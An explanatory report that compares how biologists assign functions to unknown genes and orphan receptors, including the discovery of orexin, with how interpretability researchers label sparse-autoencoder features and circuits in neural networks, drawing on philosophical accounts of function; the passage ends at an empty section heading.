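# Assigning Function to Unexplained Features and Circuits in Neural Networks with Strategies from Biology

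## Components found before their function is known

Functional annotation means finding out what each part of a complex system does. The parts are mostly genes and proteins in biology, and pieces of a network's internal activity in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers can now separate these pieces by the thousand or the million. Both fields have long lists of parts whose function nobody knows. Biologists have worked on theirs for decades, and this report starts from their methods.

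### Genes first, functions later

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for making a molecule, usually a protein. For most of the twentieth century, geneticists worked from trait to gene, an approach called forward genetics. They collected mutants, bred them and mapped the gene responsible, which is why many genes are named after a defect. The fruit fly gene *rosy*, for example, is named after the eye colour of flies in which it is faulty. Forward genetics could not find a gene whose loss affected none of the traits that geneticists examined.

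With genome sequencing, biologists began to find genes before knowing what they do. A machine reads the DNA and software picks out the stretches that have the form of a gene, and neither step requires knowing what the protein does. Sequencing the human genome and others revealed thousands of proteins that earlier biochemistry and genetics had missed, according to *Functional unknomics* (Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues, 2023). In 1996, baker's yeast became the first organism with a cell nucleus to have its genome completely sequenced. About a decade later, far more than 1,000 of its protein-coding genes still had no characterised function, according to *Did the early full genome sequencing of yeast boost gene function discovery?* Biologists therefore turned to reverse genetics, in which they disrupt a known gene and look for what changes in the organism.

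Biologists also still face the older problem of knowing an activity but not the gene responsible for it. In *PomBase in 2026*, Carme, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) keep a list of such activities in fission yeast. Geneticists detected one of them, allantoinase activity, more than 40 years ago, and nobody has yet found its gene.

The share of genes counted as unknown depends heavily on how "unknown" is defined. In *The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?*, Vaccaro, Mengoni and Fagorzi (2026) count a gene as unknown if it lacks both direct experimental evidence of a role and an informative resemblance to a characterised protein, even if a database has automatically assigned it a label. By this definition, 40 to 60% of the protein-coding genes in genomes and metagenomes (DNA sequenced in bulk from a sample such as soil or seawater) have no known function. In cultured bacteria,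 the share ranges from 20 to 86% and tends to rise with genome size. Some of these genes are "false unknowns", meaning that someone has established their function but the genome's annotation doesn't include it.

*A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling* (Feuermann, Mi and colleagues, 2025) assigns at least one function to about 82% of human genes. The two papers that presented the draft human genome in 2001 assigned functions to about 40% and 58%. Much of the present coverage is inferred from other species, since experimental evidence alone covers 68% of human genes (*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*).

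| Genes counted | Share unknown | What makes a gene count as unknown | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomes and metagenomes | 40–60% | No direct experiment and no informative resemblance to a characterised protein | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| *E. coli* K12, a laboratory bacterium | 15.5% (738 genes) | No experimental evidence of function | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Fission yeast | 12% (616 of 5,058) | No broad term for a biological process in the species' database | Carme and colleagues |
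| Human | About 18% | No function assigned by models that pool experiments on related genes | Feuermann and colleagues |

The human figure depends heavily on the counting rule. Vaccaro and colleagues cite roughly 10% for the same genome, counting only genes with neither a validated nor a predicted function. The unknown share is also shrinking unevenly. Rocha and colleagues give each family of related proteins a "knownness" score, which counts its database annotations and can weight them by the quality of the evidence. Over ten years, the share of families containing human proteins that scored 2 or less fell from 43% to 23%, but the families that were already best known in 2010 received the most new publications.

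### Receptors without a known signal

A receptor is a protein that binds particular molecules, called ligands, and then sets off a response in the cell. G protein-coupled receptors are the largest class of membrane proteins in the human genome. Each is a single chain that crosses the cell membrane seven times. Ligands generally act on it from outside the cell, and most of these receptors pass the signal to G proteins, which relay it inside the cell. Alexander, Davenport and colleagues (2025), in *The Concise Guide to PHARMACOLOGY 2025/26*, put their number in humans at about 800. Roughly half serve the senses, mainly smell, and most drugs in clinical use target the others.

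Biologists can recognise such a receptor from its gene sequence alone, before they know what activates it. Until its natural ligand is established, it is called an orphan receptor. To find the ligand, pharmacologists make cells produce the receptor and test candidate ligands on it. They call this approach reverse pharmacology, since it runs in the opposite direction to classical drug discovery. The first two successes came in 1988, with a serotonin receptor and a dopamine receptor (Jobe and Vijayan, 2024, *Orphan G protein-coupled receptors*).

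Many receptors are still orphans. *International Union of Basic and Clinical Pharmacology. CXXII* (Alexander, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a review for the body that names receptors, assessed 67 orphans in class A, the biggest family. For 25 of them, nobody has identified a natural agonist (a ligand that activates the receptor). Another 32 have at least one candidate that needs further work, and for the other 10 the reviewers saw plausible grounds for ending orphan status. Six of the 25 have no clear pharmacology and no reported effect of disrupting the gene. These counts exclude the smell receptors, more than 80% of which are orphans according to *Deciphering olfactory receptor binding mechanisms*.

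(An "orphan gene" is something else, namely a gene with no recognisable relatives in other species. Bernard Dujon introduced that term for yeast in 1996, as *Orphan and de novo Genes in Fungi and Animals* explains.)

### Why single neurons are poor units

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the numbers it receives. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces one list, or vector, of activations per token. In some layers, each entry in the vector is the activation of one artificial neuron. The network would be easier to interpret if each neuron represented one thing.

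A single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in an image model responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

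One proposed cause is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, called a direction. These directions overlap, but only a few features are present in any one input, so the network can usually distinguish the features.

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs even without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with a toy case. Take four equally common inputs A, B, C and D, each with a different correct next token, and a single neuron that can only be on or off. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts the token after A perfectly but has to guess among three tokens for the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Because training reduces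 loss, it favours the neuron that fires for two unrelated inputs.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If neurons are the wrong units, one option is to learn better ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger network. Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

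Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

$W_e$ is a table of learned weights, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a vector of length 1 in the same space as $x$, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small:

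$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term penalises total activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given input, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for that sparsity. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe a common variant in which the encoder keeps only the K largest activations and the loss has no activity penalty.

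A small example shows how this works and where it has trouble. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three features, with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$. The offsets are zero, and the encoder uses the same three directions as its weights.

- **One feature present.** The network represents feature 2 at strength 5, so $x = (-3, 4)$. The encoder computes −3, 5 and −1.4, and ReLU turns these into 0, 5 and 0. The decoder returns $5 \times d_2 = (-3, 4)$, an exact reconstruction.
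- **Two features present.** The network represents features 1 and 2, both at strength 5, so $x = (2, 4)$. The encoder computes 2, 2 and −4.4. It picks out the right two features at less than half their strength, and the decoder returns (0.8, 1.6).

The first neuron's value changes with all three features, so anyone who studied that neuron alone would find it polysemantic. The encoder separates the features perfectly as long as only one is active at a time. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, which leaves room for many directions that barely overlap, so the encoder can separate several features that are active at once.

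Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 features closely. Later dictionaries are much larger but still miss part of what the network does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a dictionary of 16 million features for OpenAI's GPT-4. When the dictionary's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's own activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

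A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. In an example that Peng and colleagues take from Lindsey and co-workers, a language model adds 36 and 59 by combining a feature for a final digit of 5 with another for sums of roughly 40 plus 50 to get 95. Ablation replaces a component's activity with zero, its average or its value on another input. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations. In the two-neuron example, setting feature 2 to zero changes the activations from (−3, 4) to (0, 0), while adding three units of feature 1 to the original activations gives (0, 4).

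### A parts list without functions

The SAE's loss doesn't measure meaning. Training produces a few thousand or a few million numbered directions, and researchers still have to find out what each one does, as they do with the genes listed by sequencing. Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability into two approaches. Researchers can start from a concept and look for components that match it, as forward genetics starts from a trait and looks for the gene. Or they can take the network apart and ask what each component does, as reverse genetics starts from a gene and looks for its function.

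Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful when the researcher does not know in advance what to look for. SAEs had done badly in two large comparisons where the researcher named the concept in advance. In one, a classifier that used SAE features did no better on 113 classification tasks than one that used the raw activations. In the other, prompting a model to bring up a chosen concept worked better than steering it with a feature. Raw activations contain everything that the SAE's reconstruction of them contains, and more, so an SAE adds little when the task is to detect a named concept.

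SAEs can help, however, with a question such as which properties of a news headline predict clicks. The SAE supplies candidate features, and the researcher keeps those that predict clicks and turns their labels into hypotheses. These hypotheses held up better than ones from topic models or from prompting a language model. Peng and colleagues grant that someone who cares mainly about control, such as steering, could accept all this and still see no reason to put more work into SAEs.

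"Unknown" has a weaker meaning here than in genomics. Peng and colleagues mean that the researcher could not have specified the concept that answers the question, though the concept itself may be as familiar as surprise. The method therefore works only if someone can already label the features, which is the step biologists find hard with genes. Once a hypothesis is in words, annotators can mark the headlines directly and test it without the SAE, which will often expose a careless label. This test shows whether surprise predicts clicks, but not what the feature does inside the network.

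Biologists have three main strategies for finding out what a component does, and interpretability researchers use similar ones. Biologists screen an orphan receptor, one whose ligand is unknown, against many candidate ligands. Similarly, researchers run many texts through a model and collect those that activate a feature. Biologists also knock out a gene and look for a change, which is like ablating a feature in a model. Finally, they look for the gene's counterpart in a better-studied species, much as researchers look for a similar feature in another model.

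Whether these strategies work as well on networks depends on whether their assumptions hold, and these can fail even in biology. Vaccaro and colleagues note that disrupting a gene reveals nothing if the gene isn't needed under the test conditions, and that comparison doesn't help if a gene has no relatives or only uncharacterised ones. Networks are easier to experiment on in some respects, because a researcher can record every activation, repeat a run exactly and undo an ablation. It is doubtful that comparison works as well, because related genes in two species resemble each other through descent from a common ancestral gene. Two models that start from separate random weights have no common ancestor, so any similarity between their features needs another explanation.

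## What it means to say that a component has a function

A screen shows what activates a component, and a knockout shows what changes without it. Biologists describe both results as findings about function, though they are different facts. Philosophers of biology have argued since the 1970s over what "function" should mean, and two accounts dominate. In the first, a component's function is the effect that explains why the component exists. In the second, it is the component's contribution to something the whole system can do.

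### The effect that selection kept

Larry Wright set out an early version of the historical account in *Functions* (1973). In his analysis, the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, explains the "because" in terms of natural selection, so that a trait's proper function is the effect for which it was selected. By her fuller definition, which Buller quotes, the function of a heart is whatever earlier hearts did that helped an animal's ancestors reproduce and so caused selection of the genes behind hearts.

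Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound. Pumping is the heart's function because it kept an animal's ancestors alive. The sound presumably did not help them survive, so it is a side effect.

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) bases function on copying. Very roughly, an item has the proper function of doing X if it is a copy of earlier items that did X and it exists because they did. An item can also have a derived proper function, if a device with a function of its own produced the item as a means of performing that function. Millikan defines function by history because an item can have a function it is unable to perform. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, yet pumping is still its function, and a definition based on what the heart can do now has trouble explaining why. She denies that her account overlaps with Wright's, since the "because" in his definition does not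 refer to past causes.

By Millikan's definition, if scattered molecules came together by chance into an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would have no function, however well it pumped. She accepts this odd consequence, but replies that an imaginary case can't refute a theory of what functions are. She compares her theory to the chemists' theory that water is H₂O. Nothing as complex as the double has ever arisen without the right kind of history.

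### The contribution to a capacity

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, thinks it a mistake to explain a component's presence by its function. The pointer of a sundial may be there because somebody wanted it to cast a shadow, but nobody put hearts into vertebrates for a reason. For Cummins, a function helps explain how the containing system manages to do something. Component x has the function of doing F in system S, relative to an analysis of S's capacity to do G, if two conditions hold:

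- x is able to do F in S;
- the analysis correctly explains how S does G, partly by pointing to x's ability to do F.

The heart therefore functions as a pump relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and waste. Cummins also tests his account on the heart's sound, which is harder to exclude as a function. Each part of the circulatory system makes a noise, the noises add up to a "circulatory noise", and the heartbeat explains its tempo. Under his definition, the heart then has the function of making a throbbing sound. Cummins answers that this analysis explains very little. A good analysis derives a sophisticated capacity from simpler ones of a different kind, through the way the parts work together, while this one only adds noises together. He concedes that the difference is one of degree.

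Cummins also separates function from necessity. The left kidney's function is to clear waste from the blood, although a person can live without it because the right kidney does the same job. By the same reasoning, a feature may have a function even if ablating it changes nothing.

Millikan objects that, on Cummins's account, clouds have the function of making rain relative to the water cycle, even though clouds have no purpose. She concludes that Cummins has explained what it is to function *as* something, while she has explained what it is to have a function. If she is right, the two accounts are compatible, as long as researchers make clear which sense of "function" they mean.

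### How much of the human genome is functional

*An integrated encyclopedia of DNA elements in the human genome*, published by the ENCODE consortium in 2012, assigned biochemical functions to about 80% of the genome, although only 1 to 2% codes for protein. The paper counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it encoded a defined product or showed a reproducible biochemical signature, such as binding a protein, in at least one of the cell types studied.

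In *On the immortality of television sets* (2013), Dan Graur and colleagues replied that selection has conserved less than 10% of the genome. If 80% were functional, at least 70% would be functional but not conserved, and harmful mutations could never occur there. They imagine two copies of the short sequence TATAAA. Selection has maintained one because it binds a protein that switches on a gene. The other arose by chance and binds the same protein with no further effect, but ENCODE's criterion counts it as functional too.

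In *Is junk DNA bunk?* (2013), Ford Doolittle asked what the same assays would find in other species. The pufferfish genome is about an eighth the size of the human genome, and the lungfish genome is many times larger than the human one. If the lungfish had more "functional" elements in proportion to its genome size, then either lungfish are far more complex than people or the assays detect a lot of activity that does nothing for the organism. The philosopher Garson cites Doolittle's paper to show how biologists mix two senses of "function" when they estimate how much of the genome is functional.

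Neither reply shows that selection is the only proper standard. Conservation can miss functions that evolved recently and DNA that matters only for its length. But ENCODE's criterion was too weak even as a causal-role test. Graur and colleagues say that the chance copy of TATAAA has the causal-role function of binding the protein. By Cummins's definition it has no such function, because the binding doesn't help explain anything the cell can do. In 2014, members of the consortium acknowledged in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* that a biochemical signature alone does not establish function.

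### Three statements about one protein

The Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary that databases use to describe genes, avoids some of this confusion by having curators record three things separately about a gene's product. Its molecular function is what it does at the molecular level, such as catalysing a reaction. The biological process is the larger programme to which that activity contributes, such as DNA repair. The cellular component is where in the cell the product acts.

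Cytochrome c, for example, is a small protein that transfers electrons as part of respiration, in the space between the two membranes of a mitochondrion. If it escapes into the rest of the cell, it helps start programmed cell death, so the process it takes part in depends on where it is. A biologist can know a protein's molecular function without knowing which process it contributes to, so the list of unknown genes in fission yeast can include some whose proteins have a known molecular function.

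### Trigger, effect and role

Claims about features need a similar division. A feature's *trigger* is the kind of input that activates it. Its *effect* is what changes downstream when researchers ablate the feature or steer with it. Its *role* is what it contributes to a larger computation. A role is a function in Cummins's sense, so describing one is incomplete without naming the capacity that the feature helps to explain.

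The addition of 36 and 59, in which one feature stands for a final digit of 5, shows how the two schemes line up:

| Gene Ontology | Cytochrome c | For features | The final-digit feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular function | Transfers electrons | Trigger and effect | Active on sums that end in 5; makes answers ending in 5 more likely |
| Biological process | Respiration, cell death | Role | Supplies the last digit when the model adds |
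| Cellular component | Between the membranes of a mitochondrion | Location | The layer and the token where it is active |

In this example the trigger and the effect concern the same digit, but in real dictionaries they often differ. For instance, a feature might be active on text inside brackets and make a closing bracket more likely. The label "text in brackets" would then describe the feature's trigger correctly but leave out its effect.

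### A feature that no later layer reads

A feature can have a trigger but no effect on the rest of the network. Take the layer of two neurons from the earlier example, with feature directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose the rest of the network receives only one number from this layer, $0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$. When feature 2 is active at strength 5, the activations are (−3, 4) and the number is −2.4 + 2.4 = 0. Ablating the feature changes the activations to (0, 0), but the number is still 0. Feature 1 does affect the number, since adding three units of it to the original activations gives (0, 4) and raises the number to 2.4.

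Feature 2 has no effect on the output at any strength, even if it responds only to Korean text and its label predicts its activations perfectly. An SAE would still learn it, because the SAE's loss rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations whether or not a later layer uses them.

Feature 2 is in the position of the chance copy of TATAAA. It has no causal role in anything the network does with text, though it does have one relative to the network's "capacity" to carry information about Korean, an analysis about as useful as the one of circulatory noise. It has no selected effect at present either. Training adjusts the network according to how the loss responds, and the loss doesn't respond to feature 2. (It could be a leftover from an earlier stage of training, when a later layer did read it.)

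Even the statement that feature 2 *represents* Korean is open to doubt. According to teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on functions that selection has established. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that these theories presuppose organised downstream use, without which selection has nothing to act on. On that view, a detector whose output is not used downstream represents nothing, although a researcher can still learn from it, much as a doctor learns from the sound of a heart.

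In a real network, it is hard to show that no later component uses a feature. A later layer may use it only in combination with another feature that was absent from all the test inputs. If ablating the feature has no effect, that is therefore evidence only about the inputs tested.

### Whether training can play the part of selection

For a component of a network to have a selected effect, some process must have kept it because of what it did. Proponents of such theories usually allow natural selection "or some other similar process", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. The candidate here is gradient descent, the standard training method. At each step, a program calculates how the loss $L$ would respond to a small change in each weight $w$, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

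$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

$\eta$ sets the step size. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes gradient descent as a selective force that acts on randomly initialised weights, strengthening patterns that reduce error and weakening others. Whether this is more than an analogy depends on what counts as selection.

For a component to have a function, it must persist because of its effects. Gradient descent meets this condition well because the size and direction of each weight's step depend on that weight's own influence on the loss, whereas a useless gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one. But a weight with no influence on the loss stays near its random starting value unless some other term in training shrinks it, so its presence in the trained network doesn't show that it has a function.

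Training resembles natural selection less closely in its randomness. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) gives three conditions for a general form of selection: a system's features vary randomly, some states last longer than others, and each state's persistence resembles that of recent states. The paper includes neural networks among its examples. A network's initial weights are random, and so is the choice of training data at each step, but the step itself is directed toward lower loss, whereas mutation is undirected. This difference probably does little to weaken claims about function, because the historical account requires a component's effect to explain its presence, and a directed step connects the two more tightly than a random one.

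A bigger obstacle to applying Millikan's definition is that it requires copying, and a single network in training makes no copies of its parts. Arthur argues that selection needs neither copies nor a population. He gives the example of a single combination lock with 23 lettered wheels, on which one combination is tried per second. Finding a given phrase by random guessing would take about 10²⁵ years, but it takes about ten minutes if each correct letter stays in place.

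Garson also drops the requirement of copying, but he still requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting. Without that restriction, hard rocks that outlast soft ones on a beach would have the function of resisting erosion. He counts the neurons in a brain as such a population. Parts of a neural network plausibly qualify too, because once one part has reduced an error, the gradient that would have built a second part for the same job shrinks. Critics point out that rocks in a tumbler also affect one another's persistence, and Garson accepts that his earlier definition needs revision.

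Garson reports a proposal by the philosopher Brandon Conley that uses derived functions to avoid the need for copying. A synapse has a derived function if a mechanism with its own function, such as the pruning of connections in the brain, produces the synapse as a means of performing that function. Engineers likewise use training to produce networks that predict text, so the parts that training produces for this purpose could have derived functions. This approach requires the least change to Millikan's definition.

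None of these arguments applies directly to the features of a dictionary, because researchers trained the SAE after the network's weights had settled. The SAE's gradient descent kept features that helped to reconstruct activations sparsely. If that process gives a feature any function, it is to help the SAE do this. A feature has a function in the *network* only if its direction matches something that the network's weights produce and use. Although cells were copying genes long before anyone sequenced them, a feature's match to something the network uses is a hypothesis that needs testing.

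Causal-role claims are therefore safer for features, but they don't allow for malfunction in Millikan's sense. Suppose a feature responds to Korean text and occasionally to strings of emoji. If training kept the underlying direction because it helped with Korean, the emoji activations are errors on Millikan's account, whereas on the causal-role account they are part of what the feature does. A researcher who treats the emoji as noise and leaves them out of the label is making a claim about the network's training history, usually without having examined it.

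### From represented information to causal role

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes principles for inferring mechanisms from measurements. These principles do not depend on how a component arose, and two of them cover the steps from trigger to effect and from effect to role.

One principle is to distinguish information that a system *represents*, meaning that an observer can decode it, from information that the system *uses*. Scientists can decode the category of a seen object from activity across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models also encode linguistic properties that their training task did not require. How accurately a small classifier can read a property from the activations is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depends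 on that property. To test for use, Hu and colleagues advise removing or changing the information and checking whether later computations change as expected. Feature 2 in the two-neuron example would fail this check.

A component's causal relevance (whether it affects behaviour) differs from its causal role (what it does to produce that behaviour). When researchers briefly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing immediately gets worse. If they destroy the region permanently, the singing deteriorates and then recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so the immediate damage exaggerates what the region itself does. Ablations in neural networks are similarly hard to interpret because later components can partly compensate for the ablated one. An effect on behaviour is therefore consistent with several accounts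 of what the component does.

To choose among possible functions for a component, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation and predicting from it what should change, where and when, and what should stay the same. If the final-digit feature supplies the last digit of a sum, ablating it while the model adds 36 and 59 should disrupt the 5 in 95 but leave the 9 mostly intact. A general drop in accuracy would show that the feature is relevant to addition, but would not support the claim that it supplies the last digit.

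Researchers should also treat their choice of unit, whether neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis, and should expect results to depend on the method of measurement. Once they have candidate roles for the parts, they should test how those roles depend on one another. In mice preparing a movement, activity in one half of a motor area recovered quickly after scientists silenced that half alone, but not after they silenced both halves. Evidently, either half can keep the plan and restore it in the other, which studying only one half could not have revealed. Finally, researchers should check what stays constant across conditions and, if necessary, choose a different unit.

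### Borrowing the life sciences' way of working

These principles are more useful for exposing weak inferences than for suggesting what a component might do. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, concentrate on discovery and argue that sufficiently complex AI systems are best studied as biologists study organisms. Methods that explain one output at a time, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced it, don't reveal how the system works as a whole. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label would show what misled the model but not why. Researchers could explain the error after finding neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of things and to written words.

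Researchers who take this approach break a capacity into simpler ones, assign each to a part of the system, intervene on the parts, and rebuild the whole from what they have learned. Kästner and Crook's main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team synthesised images that strongly activate particular neurons, sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families, and traced the connections from the curve detectors back to the input. They checked the neurons on natural images, then used artificial curves to help rule out that the neurons recognised only a few specific curved objects. Finally, they set the weights of a new curve-detecting circuit by hand, and it responded much like the original.

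Kästner and Crook answer the objection that biologists still don't understand the brain by replying that networks are much easier to experiment on. They respond to the worry that networks may not divide into parts with separate functions by saying that this is a matter of degree and that researchers can find out only by trying. The curve detectors are encouraging, but they are unusually easy to test because anyone can draw a curve at a chosen angle and know how a detector should respond to it. Few features of a language model have a trigger that a researcher can define so exactly.

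The hand-built circuit also shows how much of a circuit's behavior we can explain by causal role, without referring to its history. Nobody trained the hand-built circuit, so it lacks any selected effects that training might have given the original, yet it detects curves in much the same way.

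## How biologists find what an orphan receptor responds to

Pharmacologists usually begin the search for an orphan receptor's function by looking for the natural ligand that activates it. They can do this without knowing what the receptor does, because most G protein-coupled receptors signal through a few shared pathways inside the cell. By detecting activity in those pathways, they can test almost any of these receptors against almost any substance.

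### Screening for a ligand, step by step

Pharmacologists usually first check which tissues make the receptor and whether mice without it are abnormal, to judge whether its ligand is worth looking for. They then insert the receptor's gene into cells that grow well in a dish, such as HEK293 cells (from human kidney) or CHO cells (from hamster ovary). The cells make the receptor and move it to their outer membrane. In the 1990s, Masashi Yanagisawa, Takeshi Sakurai and colleagues used cells with orphan receptors inserted this way to detect unknown ligands in tissue, as Sakurai explains in *Orexin and Orexin Receptors*.

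The next choice is the readout, a change in the cell that shows when the receptor is active. Some G proteins make the cell release stored calcium, which a fluorescent dye can reveal. Others raise or lower the level of cyclic AMP (cAMP), a small molecule that relays signals within the cell. Pharmacologists can also measure recruitment of arrestin, a protein that attaches to many activated receptors. In *Constitutively active orphan G protein-coupled receptors through the lenses of cryo-electron microscopy*, Argerich, Muñoz-Reyes and colleagues (2025) caution against comparing the sizes of responses across readouts. The cell amplifies a signal on its way from the receptor to cAMP, so weak activation can look strong in a cAMP readout.

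Biologists then need candidate ligands to test. Jobe and Vijayan list several sources, including the ligands of similar receptors, well-known transmitters tried more or less at random, and tissue extracts. Testing a pure substance gives an immediate answer, but somebody must already have discovered that substance. An extract can contain unknown ligands, but chemists then have to isolate the active one from the rest of the mixture.

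Yanagisawa's group ran extracts of rat brain through a column that separates molecules by their chemical properties, and tested each of the resulting fractions on cells with an orphan receptor then called HFGAN72. Many fractions raised calcium in the cells. According to a guide to the experiment on Davidson College's website, all but three of these also raised calcium in cells with a different orphan receptor, so most were probably acting on receptors that the cells already had. The group put one of the three specific fractions through three more columns and obtained an almost pure peptide (a short chain of amino acids), which they named orexin-A. Another of the three contained a related peptide, orexin-B. The group searched databases for a matching gene and found nothing similar, so a library of known transmitters would not have contained either peptide.

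### Reading a dose-response curve

Once they have a pure ligand, pharmacologists apply it at a range of concentrations and fit a curve to the responses:

$$E(c) = E_0 + (E_{\max} - E_0)\,\frac{c^{\,n}}{\mathrm{EC}_{50}^{\,n} + c^{\,n}}$$

Here $c$ is the concentration of the ligand, $E_0$ is the response without it, and $E_{\max}$ is the plateau at high concentrations. The EC₅₀ is the concentration that produces a response halfway between $E_0$ and $E_{\max}$, so a more potent ligand has a lower EC₅₀. The exponent $n$ sets the steepness of the curve. Potencies vary over many powers of ten, so papers usually give the pEC₅₀, which is −log₁₀ of the EC₅₀ in moles per litre.

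Murdock, Jerman and colleagues (1999), in *Characterization of recombinant human orexin receptor pharmacology*, measured calcium in CHO cells expressing one of the two human orexin receptors. At OX1, the new name for HFGAN72, orexin-A had a pEC₅₀ of 8.03 and orexin-B one of 7.30, which correspond to about 9.3 and 50 nanomolar (nM, billionths of a mole per litre). If $n$ is 1, the baseline is zero and both peptides have the same plateau, then at 10 nM orexin-A produces 10/(10 + 9.3) of the maximum, or 52%, and orexin-B produces 17%. At 1,000 nM, they produce 99% and 95%. A screen at a single high concentration would barely distinguish the two peptides, although orexin-A is about five times as potent.

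Biologists can read an EC₅₀ from a dose-response curve only if the curve levels off. In *Characterization of a putative orexin receptor in Ciona intestinalis*, biologists tested human orexins on a receptor from a sea squirt. Cells without the inserted receptor also responded weakly, so the team subtracted that response. They could not give an EC₅₀ for one fragment of orexin-A because the response was still rising at the highest concentration. Whole human orexin-A had an EC₅₀ of about 225 nM, while the sea squirt's own orexin-A had no effect.

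A substance can therefore activate a receptor without being its natural signal, in which case pharmacologists call it a surrogate ligand. Alexander, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *International Union of Basic and Clinical Pharmacology. CXXII. Applying an objective evaluation*, list several surrogate ligands for GPR52, an orphan receptor in the brain, including the artificial sweetener sucralose. That doesn't mean GPR52's function is to detect sweetener. But researchers can still use a surrogate to activate a receptor and study the receptor's effects while its natural ligand remains unknown.

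The last step is to test the candidate ligand on tissue that makes the receptor naturally. The tissue should respond to the ligand at concentrations found in the body, and the response should weaken or disappear when researchers block or remove the receptor.

### Orexin, from appetite to sleep

Yanagisawa's group first concluded, on good evidence, that the orexins control appetite, and named them after *orexis*, the Greek word for appetite. The neurons that make the peptides lie in and around the lateral hypothalamus, a brain region that biologists already associated with feeding. Rats ate more within an hour of having either peptide injected into their brains. After 48 hours without food, rats had more than twice the usual amount of the messenger RNA from which cells make orexin.

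Luis de Lecea, Greg Sutcliffe and colleagues independently discovered the same peptides while looking for genes active mainly in the hypothalamus. They named the peptides hypocretins because they saw a resemblance to the gut hormone secretin. They too suggested a role in feeding, based on where the peptides occur, according to *History of narcolepsy at Stanford University*.

Experiments soon cast doubt on the appetite explanation. Saper (2026) explains in *Mignot and Yanagisawa win Lasker prize* that the injections caused feeding in the morning, when rodents are normally asleep, but not at other times of day. Yanagisawa's group then bred mice without the orexin gene, which differed only slightly from normal mice in feeding and weight. Infrared video showed that these mice would suddenly freeze or fall asleep at night, when mice are usually awake, particularly while interacting with cagemates.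 These are typical symptoms of narcolepsy.

Meanwhile, Emmanuel Mignot's group was looking for the cause of inherited narcolepsy in dogs and traced it to a mutation in the gene for OX2, the other orexin receptor. The two groups published within two weeks of each other in August 1999. Mutations rarely cause narcolepsy in people. Most patients have instead lost the neurons that make orexin. An early test found no detectable orexin in seven of nine patients (*Hypocretin (orexin) deficiency in human narcolepsy*, 2000).

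The feeding results also fit a signal for wakefulness. A morning injection may have woken the animals, which then ate, and a hungry animal has reason to stay awake and look for food. The original idea was partly right, since Sakurai's *Roles of Orexins in the Regulation of Body Weight Homeostasis* still counts orexins as important regulators of feeding. But it missed that the most visible effect of losing orexins is trouble staying awake.

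Two receptors for the same ligand can have different roles that can't be predicted from binding data. Orexin-A binds equally well to OX1 and OX2 in Sakurai's measurements, yet mice without OX2 have symptoms of narcolepsy, while mice without OX1 show no obvious abnormality of sleep. OX1 also contributes, because mice without either receptor are more severely affected than mice that lack only OX2.

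Later drugs support the connection with sleep. Doctors now treat insomnia with drugs that block both receptors, and the US drug regulator has approved oveporexton, which activates OX2, for the form of narcolepsy in which patients lack orexin. The 1998 screen correctly identified what activates the receptors, but researchers needed experiments on whole animals to find the receptors' role in sleep.

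### Why new pairings became rare

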